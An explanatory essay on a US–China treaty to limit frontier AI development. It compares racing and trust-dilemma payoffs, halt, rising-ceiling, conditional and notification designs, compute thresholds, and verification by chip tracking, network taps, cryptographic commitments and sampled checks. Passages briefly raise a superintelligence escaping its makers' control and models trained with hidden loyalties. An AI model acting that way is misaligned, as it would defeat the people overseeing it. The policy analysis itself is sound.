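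| State A races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Rivals can face a prisoner's dilemma, where both race and get a payoff of 1 each, although both could have had 10 if neither had raced. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives such a dilemma by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Under that definition, if safety work slows progress, pausing makes a state less secure whatever its rival does.

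Katzke and Futerman argue that the race to superintelligence is really a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. These are their payoffs, again with State A's first (their own table makes sense only with the column player's first):

| Trust dilemma | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| State A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| State A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

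The two tables differ only in the payoff for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman think this payoff is low because the assumption behind the race, that superintelligence could defeat any military, also makes racing dangerous. A rival might attack to stop the project. An AI able to overpower the world's armies would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it. Whoever controlled it would also be able to overpower the rest of their own country. Secrecy does not help, because leaks let the rival keep up, and a project that does not leak gives the rival more reason to attack.

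If the rival holds back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. With these payoffs, even weak verification would give a state enough confidence in its rival to hold back.

That result depends heavily on the payoffs assumed. The threshold would rise to 50 per cent if racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, or to about 58 per cent if falling under a rival's domination were worth −10 instead of 0. The second change is hard to dismiss, because Katzke and Futerman say that states regard being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case, yet their table scores it only one point below a race.

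In one hypothetical case, the United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and become dominant if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it races to build. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the chance of Chinese dominance to below 10 per cent. Better safety techniques would make this harder in one respect, because lowering the risk of losing control would mean the agreement had to reduce the chance of Chinese dominance even further.

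The argument also fails if leaders do not believe in the danger, or if they gain from a race that hurts their country. Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that leaves the country worse off if victory would help the faction stay in power. Fearon, writing about war, doubts that two states would have much trouble with a pure trust dilemma, since they could simply talk. Washington and Beijing talk about AI but are still racing. At least one of them probably values winning the race more than Katzke and Futerman do, or suspects that the other does.

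How much a state could gain by cheating also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning the race. The agreement that raises that chance least is the most stable.

### Monitoring that reassures also exposes

Inspections could ease distrust between rivals, yet states seldom allow them. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can prove its compliance by giving its rival enough access. But that access reveals other things, such as where a base is weak or how many missiles it holds.

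Monitoring must therefore be good enough to make cheating not worthwhile, without revealing so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it has learned to attack or build up its own forces. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements. In Coe and Vaynman's model, if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. This is because perfect monitoring would leave neither side militarily worse off than having no deal, and both would save the cost of the arms race.

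Their first case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The disputes centred on Saddam Hussein's palaces and on the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons programmes and protected him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Recordings of his meetings show that he and his officials worried about how inspections would affect the regime's security. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

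Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open shipyards, where spies could count them. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military work, so limits on air forces needed inspectors. Britain refused inspections, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it did not want anyone to know.

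The Cold War cases are the most helpful for designing an agreement, because the same two rivals failed and then succeeded. Talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded once satellites could count missile silos. In talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them. The negotiators reached the INF Treaty of 1987 by settling on narrower inspections, with access to one production site and a sensor that could tell whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

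Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending, because they chose the cases and other disputes also blocked agreement. Still, internal documents from Britain, Iraq and the United States show officials worrying about this trade-off, which is better evidence than a pattern of failed talks would be.

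How bad the trade-off is for AI depends on what inspectors would have to look at. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) finds that when a technology has both civilian and military uses, arms control is easiest if the military version is easy to tell apart and is not integrated into the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman draw on this work and think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, since it would need enormous data centres and nobody would depend on it yet.

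Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, is less hopeful. The same cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking the size of a training run could learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute and where its bottlenecks are. Better AI would help inspectors detect cheating, but it would also help them infer secrets from harmless-looking records, so governments might offer less access as monitoring improved. Daley's view seems more accurate in 2026, when frontier companies train general-purpose models that they also sell.

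Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral monitor could ease the problem by reporting only whether a state had complied, though Iraq's experience shows why a government might not trust one. Better monitoring from outside a country's borders and more open societies would also help. But none of these measures would give a state a reason to agree if it didn't already have one. Daley points out that a leader who expected a durable and decisive advantage would have no incentive to accept any monitoring.

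### Conditions for an off-ramp

- The shift in power has to be small or slow enough that neither side does better by attacking now.
- Each side has to prefer the arrangement to racing, by its own estimate of the risks, and still prefer it after one of them pulls ahead.
- Each side has to think the chance that its rival is secretly racing is low enough to make holding back worthwhile.
- The first to break the deal must not gain much before the other can respond.
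- Monitoring has to show whether a state is complying without exposing secrets that would make it easier to attack or outbuild.

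## What would a treaty limiting AI development restrict?

A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to apply, because nobody can tell beforehand which training run will produce it. Treaty designs therefore restrict something that comes earlier and is easier to measure, such as the amount of computation in a training run, the chips that perform it, or what the finished model can do. The four main designs differ widely in how much they forbid.

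| Design | What it forbids | Who joins | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Training runs above a fixed size, large unmonitored groups of chips, and research that makes general AI more capable | The US and China, then nearly every other state | When safety research has a record of success, possibly after decades |
| Rising ceiling | AI above an agreed level of ability, and frontier research outside inspected data centres | The US and China, then other states with AI programmes or chip industries | In stages, with superintelligence around 2040 |
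| Conditional treaty | Nothing at first, then further development once agreed danger signs appear | At least the states with frontier developers | When members agree that the danger has passed |
| Notification | Large training runs that nobody has declared | The US and China to begin with | No natural end, since there is no cap to lift |

### A halt

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen treaty articles with a commentary on each. The central article sets limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of computation.

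| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing, and developers may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The 10²⁴ limit was already low when MIRI published the draft in November 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the year before, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. At half their theoretical speed, Huawei's data centre at Horinger would reach the limit in about three and a half hours and SpaceX's Colossus 2 in about 15 minutes. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows what size of run is dangerous and better methods will produce more capable models with the same compute.

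The draft treaty gives states 120 days to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored sites, so that people can't secretly gather enough chips to break the limit on training runs. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. That many chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Owners would keep their chips, and big data centres could stay where they are and continue running existing models. Chip factories could keep working under supervision, though the treaty's council could cap their output to prevent any country from stockpiling enough chips to quickly break out of the treaty's limits.

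The draft also restricts research, a step that Scher and colleagues call controversial and normally a bad idea. The restrictions cover methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading a training run across many small sites, and better AI chips. A technical body would sort this work into research that states must monitor and research they must ban. Drug discovery, climate modelling and other specific applications would stay legal.

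The United States and China alone would make up the council at first, and each would have a veto. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of MIRI's leaders, has another version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. It uses the same FLOP limits, but its council has 15 members and decides most questions by majority. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states, so the United States or China could be outvoted. Neither could be outvoted on the two-member council, but together they would control what every other country may build.

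Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, a member could sabotage a forbidden project by cyberattack, seize its chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members would agree not to treat this as aggression. Members could take the same measures against states that never joined. The treaty would have no end date. A member could leave on a year's notice, but during that year it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues recognise that such terms are hard to enforce, since North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions.

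This design would stop a leader from extending its lead through larger training runs or better methods but, like any cap, it would preserve the existing lead. Scher and colleagues nevertheless list giving up the American lead among the drawbacks. Both governments could reasonably consider the treaty unfair, since the United States would have to stop extending its lead and its rival would have to stop closing the gap.

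Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would lose useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers. They consider the risk of abuse smaller than the alternative, in which perhaps one to ten people end up controlling a superintelligence. They also say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

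### A ceiling that rises in step

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes slower, more open AI development instead of a long stop. Its year-by-year scenario, called Plan A, is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The deal begins with hardware. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026), who contributed to the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments would order the few companies that design and make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers, and each would send inspectors to check that the companies complied. The governments would trace existing chips through sales records and other evidence, then move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that both sides could inspect.

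The project's *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would stop large-scale AI research for about six months in 2029. Training would speed up again in the early 2030s under a limit on what the models can do, which the two governments would raise at the same time and rate. Companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would still build and sell the models. In the mid-2030s the governments would stop raising the limit for a time, at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of AIs at that level would then work on how to make more powerful AI safe. Alexander allows about ten years for this work, although in the scenario people trust AI enough by around 2040 to give it the final say over nuclear weapons.

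A limit on AI capability could let the lagging state catch up, whereas a cap on compute would preserve the leader's advantage. The leader would reach the limit first and have to wait there while the other state caught up. If both then advanced together, neither would have better models. The plan would also help the lagging state by making almost all frontier research public.

Under a rule that the AI Futures Project calls total research transparency, companies would do all their training and experiments in special research data centres. Anyone who asked could see the code, the instructions given to AIs and the AIs' written reasoning. Outsiders could rent chips there to run their own experiments on unfinished models. The models' weights and some of the training data would stay secret. Other data centres would serve customers, using only approved models.

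Publishing the research would take away much of the reason to race. A company that discovered a better method would have to share it with its competitors at once, so it would gain little from taking a dangerous shortcut to find it. Publication would also make it harder to train hidden loyalties into a model, including loyalty to the government of the country that built it.

The drawback of full openness is that secret projects could read the research too. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* estimates, very roughly, that about 67 per cent of progress in algorithms would leak. Keeping researchers behind a security boundary and releasing only edited reports would lower that to 47 per cent, and forbidding researchers to leave or communicate would lower it to 14 per cent. The plan accepts the leaks because it considers bad regulation a greater concern than secret projects, and it would limit the damage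 by slowing the discovery of new algorithms.

The plan's protection for the weights looks weaker than Alexander suggests. Everything leaving a research site would pass through a connection limited to about one megabyte a second, and Alexander writes that smuggling out a model's weights this way would take decades. But a three-terabyte file, about the size of Z.ai's planned flagship, would take 35 days if it had the connection to itself. The plan also makes a public copy of all outgoing data, which would probably matter more than the speed limit because a thief would have to disguise the weights as something else.

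Even if the two countries had equally capable models, the one with more chips could run more copies, and its economy might outgrow the other's. Plan A would therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor. This would be much more intrusive than inspecting data centres, but a treaty might have to go that far if it is meant to prevent dominance as well as accidents.

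Other countries with large AI programmes or a role in the chip supply chain would join later. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, note that it would have no global regulator. Each government would regulate its own companies while the others monitored it.

Nobody has yet shown how to measure the ceiling on ability. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit ability directly, but they chose to limit compute because no one can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Plan A's inspectors could monitor a training run and stop it early, but they might not find out that a model had passed the ceiling until it already existed.

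### A treaty that waits for danger signs

A conditional treaty would restrict less at first. States would agree now on a list of warning signs and on what they would do if one appeared. A sign might be an AI that can do most AI research without help, or one that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. Until a sign appeared, companies could continue as before.

A treaty that restricts AI development only once a set condition is met should be easier to sign than one that applies immediately. A government that doubts the danger gives up little if it turns out to be right, and neither side yet knows who will be ahead when the condition is met. If the condition were automated AI research, the treaty would stop the leader just before its lead began to compound.

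States would have trouble agreeing on when the condition had been met. Suppose the condition were that AI had doubled the pace of AI progress at any company. METR's best estimate for Anthropic is just short of that, but its other estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, and AI accounts for only part of the speed-up. The United States and China could in good faith draw opposite conclusions from that evidence.

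The leader would normally see the signs first and would have the most to lose by reporting them. For example, a foreign government relying on public information would not have learned that Anthropic's July models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold until METR's review in November, four months later.

Scher and colleagues object that waiting also makes the eventual halt harder. There would be more chips in more places, and governments might have built secret data centres. Once a dangerous model exists, controlling training is no longer enough, because someone could do harm just by running the model. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty* accepts that governments may prefer smaller steps that keep a shutdown possible, but advises against them because its authors do not expect the danger to become much clearer before it is too late.

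The treaty could address some of these problems by requiring states to register their chips and admit inspectors from the first day, leaving only the stop itself for later. Scher and colleagues suggest making it harder to leave a treaty by using chips with hardware locks that need regular approval from several countries to keep working. The same locks could make a conditional stop take effect without a new decision by the leader. Without a mechanism like this, a conditional treaty depends on the leader keeping its promise when it would gain most from breaking it.

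### Declaring large runs without capping them

The least restrictive treaty would require developers to declare large training runs and let others monitor them, but would set no maximum size. Daley's *Proving the Negative* uses an arrangement like this as its reference case. Arms control has a precedent from 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union promised each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, without limiting how many missiles either could test.

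Scher and colleagues treat notification as a step towards a halt. In their staged version of the treaty, the United States and China would first set up secure channels between senior officials. The two countries would exchange confidential yearly reports on the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems, and give notice of large training runs and deployments. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, rejects Plan A as politically unrealistic but still sees room for cooperation with China. The options Friedman names include mutual notification and supervised access to declared civilian data centres.

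Requiring states to give notice of large training runs would warn a state that was behind that the leader was trying to pull further ahead, leaving it time to negotiate, speed up or threaten, but would not stop the leader. The notice would have to come well before the run, because the largest data centres could finish even a very big one in about a week. A leader that declared every large run honestly could still pull ahead through better algorithms or by having thousands of AI researchers work on the next model. Notification would reveal little about either, since neither needs one enormous run.

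The information could also do harm, because in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams that know the race is close take fewer precautions. Notification seems most useful for preventing panic over a project that is smaller than it looks from outside, and for giving inspectors and officials practice working together before a stricter treaty requires it.

### Why a compute limit goes out of date

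Any rule written in FLOP has the problem that FLOP buy more each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three a year. If a model needs C₀ today, an equally good one will need C₀/3ᵗ after t years. For a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest run the MIRI draft allows, the figures would be:

| Years from now | Compute needed | Time on 16 H100s |
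|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP | 81 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP | 9 days |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1 day |

After a little over four years, a developer could train this model without telling anyone. A more powerful model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods would fall below the ban's 10²⁴ FLOP threshold in just over six years. If automated research made software progress four times as fast, that would happen in about a year and a half.

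Regulators could lower the limits every year, and in the MIRI draft the head of the technical body can lower them immediately for 30 days. But regulators would soon be policing ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues regard as impractical and wrong. That is the main reason their draft restricts research. A notification rule and a conditional treaty that uses compute as its warning sign have the same weakness.

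The factor of three may be too high for a world under a cap. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses evidence that many improvements help mainly in large runs. In one set of experiments, switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, from its predecessor was equivalent to using about 6 times as much compute in runs of around 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times as much at around 10¹⁷. If other advances follow that pattern, developers confined to small runs would gain less from them. But MIRI's limit is at least ten million times higher than the compute used in those experiments, so much scale-dependent progress could still happen below it.

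A sudden breakthrough would be worse than steady progress because it would come without warning. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer alone saved about two years' worth of compute. One reader of Plan A worried that a secret project might build a brain-like AI that needs far fewer chips. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* quotes a reply that people have long tried to design such systems without success, so breakthroughs of that size are probably rare. That is reasonable reassurance for a treaty lasting ten years, but much less so for one meant to last fifty, especially if AI systems are searching for the breakthroughs.

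Plan A would avoid part of this problem by limiting ability instead of FLOP, so a cheaper method would let a company reach the same ceiling for less money. Outside the inspected sites, though, secret projects would learn cheaper methods from open research and benefit just as much. Plan A therefore favors progress from more chips, which inspectors can count, over progress from new ideas, which nobody can take back. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed the reverse, letting algorithms improve while heavily restricting the supply of chips, and thought this might gain 15 to 30 years.

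### Gains that come after training

Developers can improve a finished model by training it further on particular skills, connecting it to better tools, or letting it work on a problem for longer. Working for longer uses more compute each time the model runs but none in training. The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* warns that rapid growth in this use of compute could undermine rules based on training compute.

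The MIRI draft covers some of these gains. Its separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of older models, including the 50 to 100 that had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Its research ban extends to better ways of running models. But the draft does not stop anyone from finding better prompts for old models, and it lets owners of existing chips run existing models indefinitely. The technical body would test models for unexpected gains and could then tighten the rules.

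Running a model can also help to train the next one. A developer can have a model think for a long time about hard problems, keep the good answers and train a successor to produce them quickly. The draft defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so producing those answers arguably does not count towards the limit. Inspectors would have to catch this practice through the list of approved techniques.

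One of the draft's assumptions is also out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw no clear sign that running existing models could do much to advance superintelligence. They wrote that if AI could substantially automate its own development, a treaty would need to control how people use models as well as how they train them. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is close to this point or has already reached it. A halt signed in 2027 would therefore have to include supervision of how models are used, which is harder and more intrusive than the 2025 draft implies.

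Plan A already sets different rules for different uses of AI. AIs that work on AI research would run only inside the inspected research sites. AIs that build robots or chips, or study dangerous diseases, could run elsewhere, but their operators would have to keep records of what the AIs did. Ordinary uses could stay private, with the strongest privacy reserved for models behind the frontier. Of the four designs, Plan A best suits the AI of late 2026 and needs the most supervision.

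### Halting or slowing?

Supporters of slowing down argue that no treaty lasts. Alexander notes that the START agreements on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely survived two years. If a treaty has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 60 per cent chance of lasting ten years but only a 28 per cent chance of lasting 25. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the small share of chips that inspectors miss would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Both are reasons to make quick use of the time a treaty provides, with help from AI that is good enough to do safety research.

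MIRI doubts that using AI for safety research would be safe or sufficient, since any AI able to solve the problem may already be too dangerous to trust. Scher and colleagues call a plan that relies on such research an irresponsible gamble, and want the option of a halt lasting decades. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it could easily be too short.

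A treaty's value in preventing dominance depends partly on what the rivals would have if it failed. After a halt, they would resume from roughly today's models, with the American lead intact and still some way from superintelligence. If Plan A collapsed after reaching its pause, they would start nearly level, but with AI as good as the best human experts and much larger data centres. On the scenario's default path, superintelligence comes about two months after AI that outperforms those experts. A head start of a few weeks could then decide the outcome, so the plan also places each side's new computers where the other could force their destruction.

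A halt therefore looks better if the treaty is likely to break down within a few years, and Plan A looks better if the treaty can hold for about ten years but not fifty. One of the scenario's authors concedes that a full stop might be the better plan. Governments could sign before choosing between the two, because both designs begin by finding the chips and stopping large training runs, but they would first have to agree on who can restart those runs. MIRI's council can relax its limits only if the United States and China both agree. Plan A's ceiling also rises only if both countries raise it, so a refusal by either would turn the slowdown into a halt.

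## Could cheating be detected in time?

A state that has signed a limit on AI could break it in a data centre that inspectors already visit, or in one they don't know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the work a state declares is real and within the rules, and that the state is doing no other AI work, whether on unreported chips or during unexplained hours at a known site.

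Both tasks must be finished early enough for other states to respond within the breakout time, which is how long a cheater needs to gain a decisive advantage. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a banned training run after the developer has trained and copied the model, they are too late to warn anyone.

### Looking inside a declared data centre

From the air, a data centre training a banned model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think power use would not reliably distinguish the two if a government were trying to deceive inspectors. Companies could report their own activities, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that such reports do not replace outside checks.

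Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence, which they call layers.

| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps a protected record of what it runs | A state may not trust chips that its rival designed or made |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy the traffic between chips, for comparison with the declared work | Nobody has shown how to prove from traffic that only the declared work ran |
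| Sensors | Meters record power use and similar signals, and inspectors re-run some of the work to see whether the totals add up | Inspectors need trusted computers for the re-runs, and a cheater could design work to fool them |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | A project may have few staff, all of them loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
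| National intelligence | Governments use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Other countries may not believe the findings |

They think each layer, once fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to get past all of them. Six independent layers that each had an even chance of catching a violation would together miss it one time in 64. Real layers would be less independent, because a government that can frighten its engineers out of reporting a violation can also coach them for interviews.

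The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, but most of the technical equipment does not exist yet. Some AI chips already have secure boot, which lets only approved software start, and confidential computing, which hides data even from the machine's operator. Engineers would still have to build suitable taps and sensors, tamper-proof cases for servers, and small computer clusters that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, outline a plausible solution to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that cheaters could get around the technical layers until much more research is done.

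A cruder method would make banned training impractical without anyone inspecting what the chips compute. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange huge sets of numbers, while chips that answer questions mostly send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. If a group could send only 10 megabytes a second, passing on one full update to a model with a trillion parameters would take about 28 hours at one byte per number. The limit would barely slow text. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication, so a limit that works now may not work in five years.

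Monitoring equipment could also help someone entrench a lead. If the devices that monitor chips can also switch them off, whoever controls the devices could shut down the other side's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Checking work without reading it

Inspectors who could read everything would learn a laboratory's best methods and perhaps some military secrets. Coe and Vaynman blame this trade-off for the rarity of arms control. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a four-step process in which a jointly trusted data centre would examine the work and inspectors would see only the verdict.

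1. While a data centre works, monitoring hardware turns the code, data and model behind each job into short strings of characters called cryptographic commitments. Inspectors receive the strings, which don't reveal the originals. Altering an original would produce a different string.
2. The parties jointly build and guard a neutral data centre that can process secret files without letting either side read them.
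3. Inspectors pick a past job, and its owner submits the original files there. The neutral data centre recalculates the strings. If they match, the files are the ones the owner really used.
4. Programs test the files against the rules, for example by checking the size of a training run. Only the result comes out.

Existing chips with confidential computing could produce the commitments, so verification could start quickly on part of the world's compute. But American inspectors would then have to trust Huawei's chips, and Chinese inspectors Nvidia's. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They suggest instead putting new devices in the network and inspecting the surrounding hardware. These devices could use older, simpler chips, which the two sides could manufacture together. Running both systems at once would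 give each government a second way to check.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya, assumes that the two sides will never trust the same chip. Each side would make its own minimal monitoring devices, and the devices would calculate the same strings separately and compare them. The original files would never leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form, because the tests would run on isolated machines there. The two sides would therefore not have to argue about who hosts a neutral data centre. Guards and cameras would have to protect the equipment for as long as the treaty lasted.

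Harack and colleagues deliberately choose assumptions that make verification hard: developers can spread training over many small sites with little loss, algorithms improve quickly, and armies and spy agencies use AI for their most sensitive work. Even so, they think a few years of serious effort could make rules for data centres verifiable, though they are much less hopeful about rules for AI inside weapons.

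### How long it would take and what it would cost

| Tool | Where it stands | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, chip counts and cameras | Available | None, once governments grant access |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Used in other fields | Short |
| Confidential computing | Present on some leading chips | Short for those chips, if they can withstand attacks by states |
| Network taps and similar add-on devices | Need design, manufacture and testing | Several months to two years |
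| New security features inside AI chips | Need new generations of chips | Several years |
| The full Oxford scheme | Unbuilt | A few years |

Researchers disagree about how soon add-on devices could be ready. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might design, build and install some of them in as little as several months. Scher and Thiergart allow up to two years to design and test one version, not counting the time to fit it to existing chips. *Introducing Plan A* gives an estimate of one or two years for the plan's monitoring technology. Its author, Scott Alexander, has recommended grants to organisations developing that technology, so he knows the field but also has some reason to be hopeful about it.

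None of these periods has ended yet, and some have barely begun. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November, still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need research and testing. IFP, an American think tank, wants government and industry to form a consortium that would build test hardware and one fully verifiable data centre. If AI that outperforms the best human researchers arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, the full Oxford scheme will probably come too late for the first treaty.

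Physical access could make up for some of the missing verification technology. Inspectors could immediately count chips and install cameras. They could also confirm that a data centre is switched off, which is much easier than confirming what it is computing. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), a blogger who does not claim to be an expert, argues that a pause signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that verification tools would later allow them to reopen. That seems right. Without those tools, a treaty could still stop training, but it would also stop much of the useful work that the same chips do, and few governments would accept that for long.

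Estimates of cost are much less developed than estimates of time. Harack and colleagues do not settle what their network devices would cost. For equipment added to existing data centres, Cankaya sets a target of less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1 per cent. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, a site with 100,000 of them would have about $3.1 billion of chips. Meeting the target would mean monitoring the site for less than about $310 million, and ideally less than $31 million. Even the higher figure looks affordable for companies that build such sites, but the target is based on what Cankaya thinks buyers would accept, and a working system might cost more.

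### How many checks are enough?

Inspectors don't need to examine every job. If a fraction f of the logged work is false and they check n randomly chosen pieces of it, the chance of finding at least one false piece is:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of the entries in a log are false, 300 random checks have a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent, chance of finding at least one of them. The chance is about the same whether the log has a hundred thousand entries or a billion.

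| Share of the log that is false | Checks needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding some |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | about 3,000 |
| 0.01 per cent | about 30,000 |

When inspectors choose log entries at random to check, they must give larger jobs more weight. Suppose a log has a million entries, and one of them is a banned training run that used 1 per cent of the site's computing time. A random sample of 300 entries would have only a 0.03 per cent chance of including it. If inspectors instead picked 300 random hours of chip time and looked up what each chip was doing, they would have a 95 per cent chance of sampling the banned run. Their chance of detecting it would fall to 78 per cent if the check identified a false entry only half the time.

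Cankaya argues that sampling favours the inspectors because a government that wants to keep its cheating secret has to avoid detection every time. It should hold back if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, is greater than the expected gain. This argument is convincing for small violations but less so when the prize is lasting dominance. A government might accept almost any penalty for that, especially if it expected to be too strong to punish by the time others tried. Inspectors would then need to make detection likely and also keep any undetected cheating too small to matter.

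Honest mistakes can also cause mismatches. If one honest check in a thousand fails because of a software fault or a corrupted bit, 300 checks of honest work will produce at least one mismatch about 26 per cent of the time. A treaty would soon collapse if it treated every mismatch as a violation, but excusing them all would let cheaters blame the equipment. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for common errors beforehand and agree on a series of deeper investigations that ends with a finding of either error or cheating.

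Inspectors cannot find unlogged work by sampling the log. Instead, they would add up the chip time that the declared jobs should have used and compare the total with what the site had available. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the declared jobs account for only 70 million, inspectors have to find out whether chips were idle, broken or doing something else during the remaining 2 million. They also need to estimate how efficiently each job ran, and a 5 per cent error could cause them to miss work that used about 5 per cent of the site's chip time. Baker and colleagues list this kind of estimate as an unsolved problem.

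Even an accurate log can leave room for argument about what the work was for. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log all their computing and publish the share that goes to making AI more capable. In its example, that share is 66 per cent without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one. Dean and Larsen, who also worked on Plan A, conclude that basic logging could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to exploit loopholes. They think more thorough audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, a company that reported 20 per cent might really be using 26, but inspectors could still tell that it had slowed down a great deal.

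### Finding chips that nobody declared

Scher and Thiergart recommend finding hidden chips by tracking them from the factory. Searching the world for secret data centres would work poorly because developers may be able to link many small sites into one large training system, and small sites are easy to miss. Chips are easier to track because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced ones, according to the United Nations brief. Inspectors could count the chips leaving factories, count those in declared data centres and investigate any difference.

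New chips could help by proving roughly where they are. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key that identifies the chip and uses it elsewhere, so the chip has to resist tampering.

Smuggling past American export controls shows how easily a count of a country's AI chips can go wrong. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI compute in China and eight times the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site.

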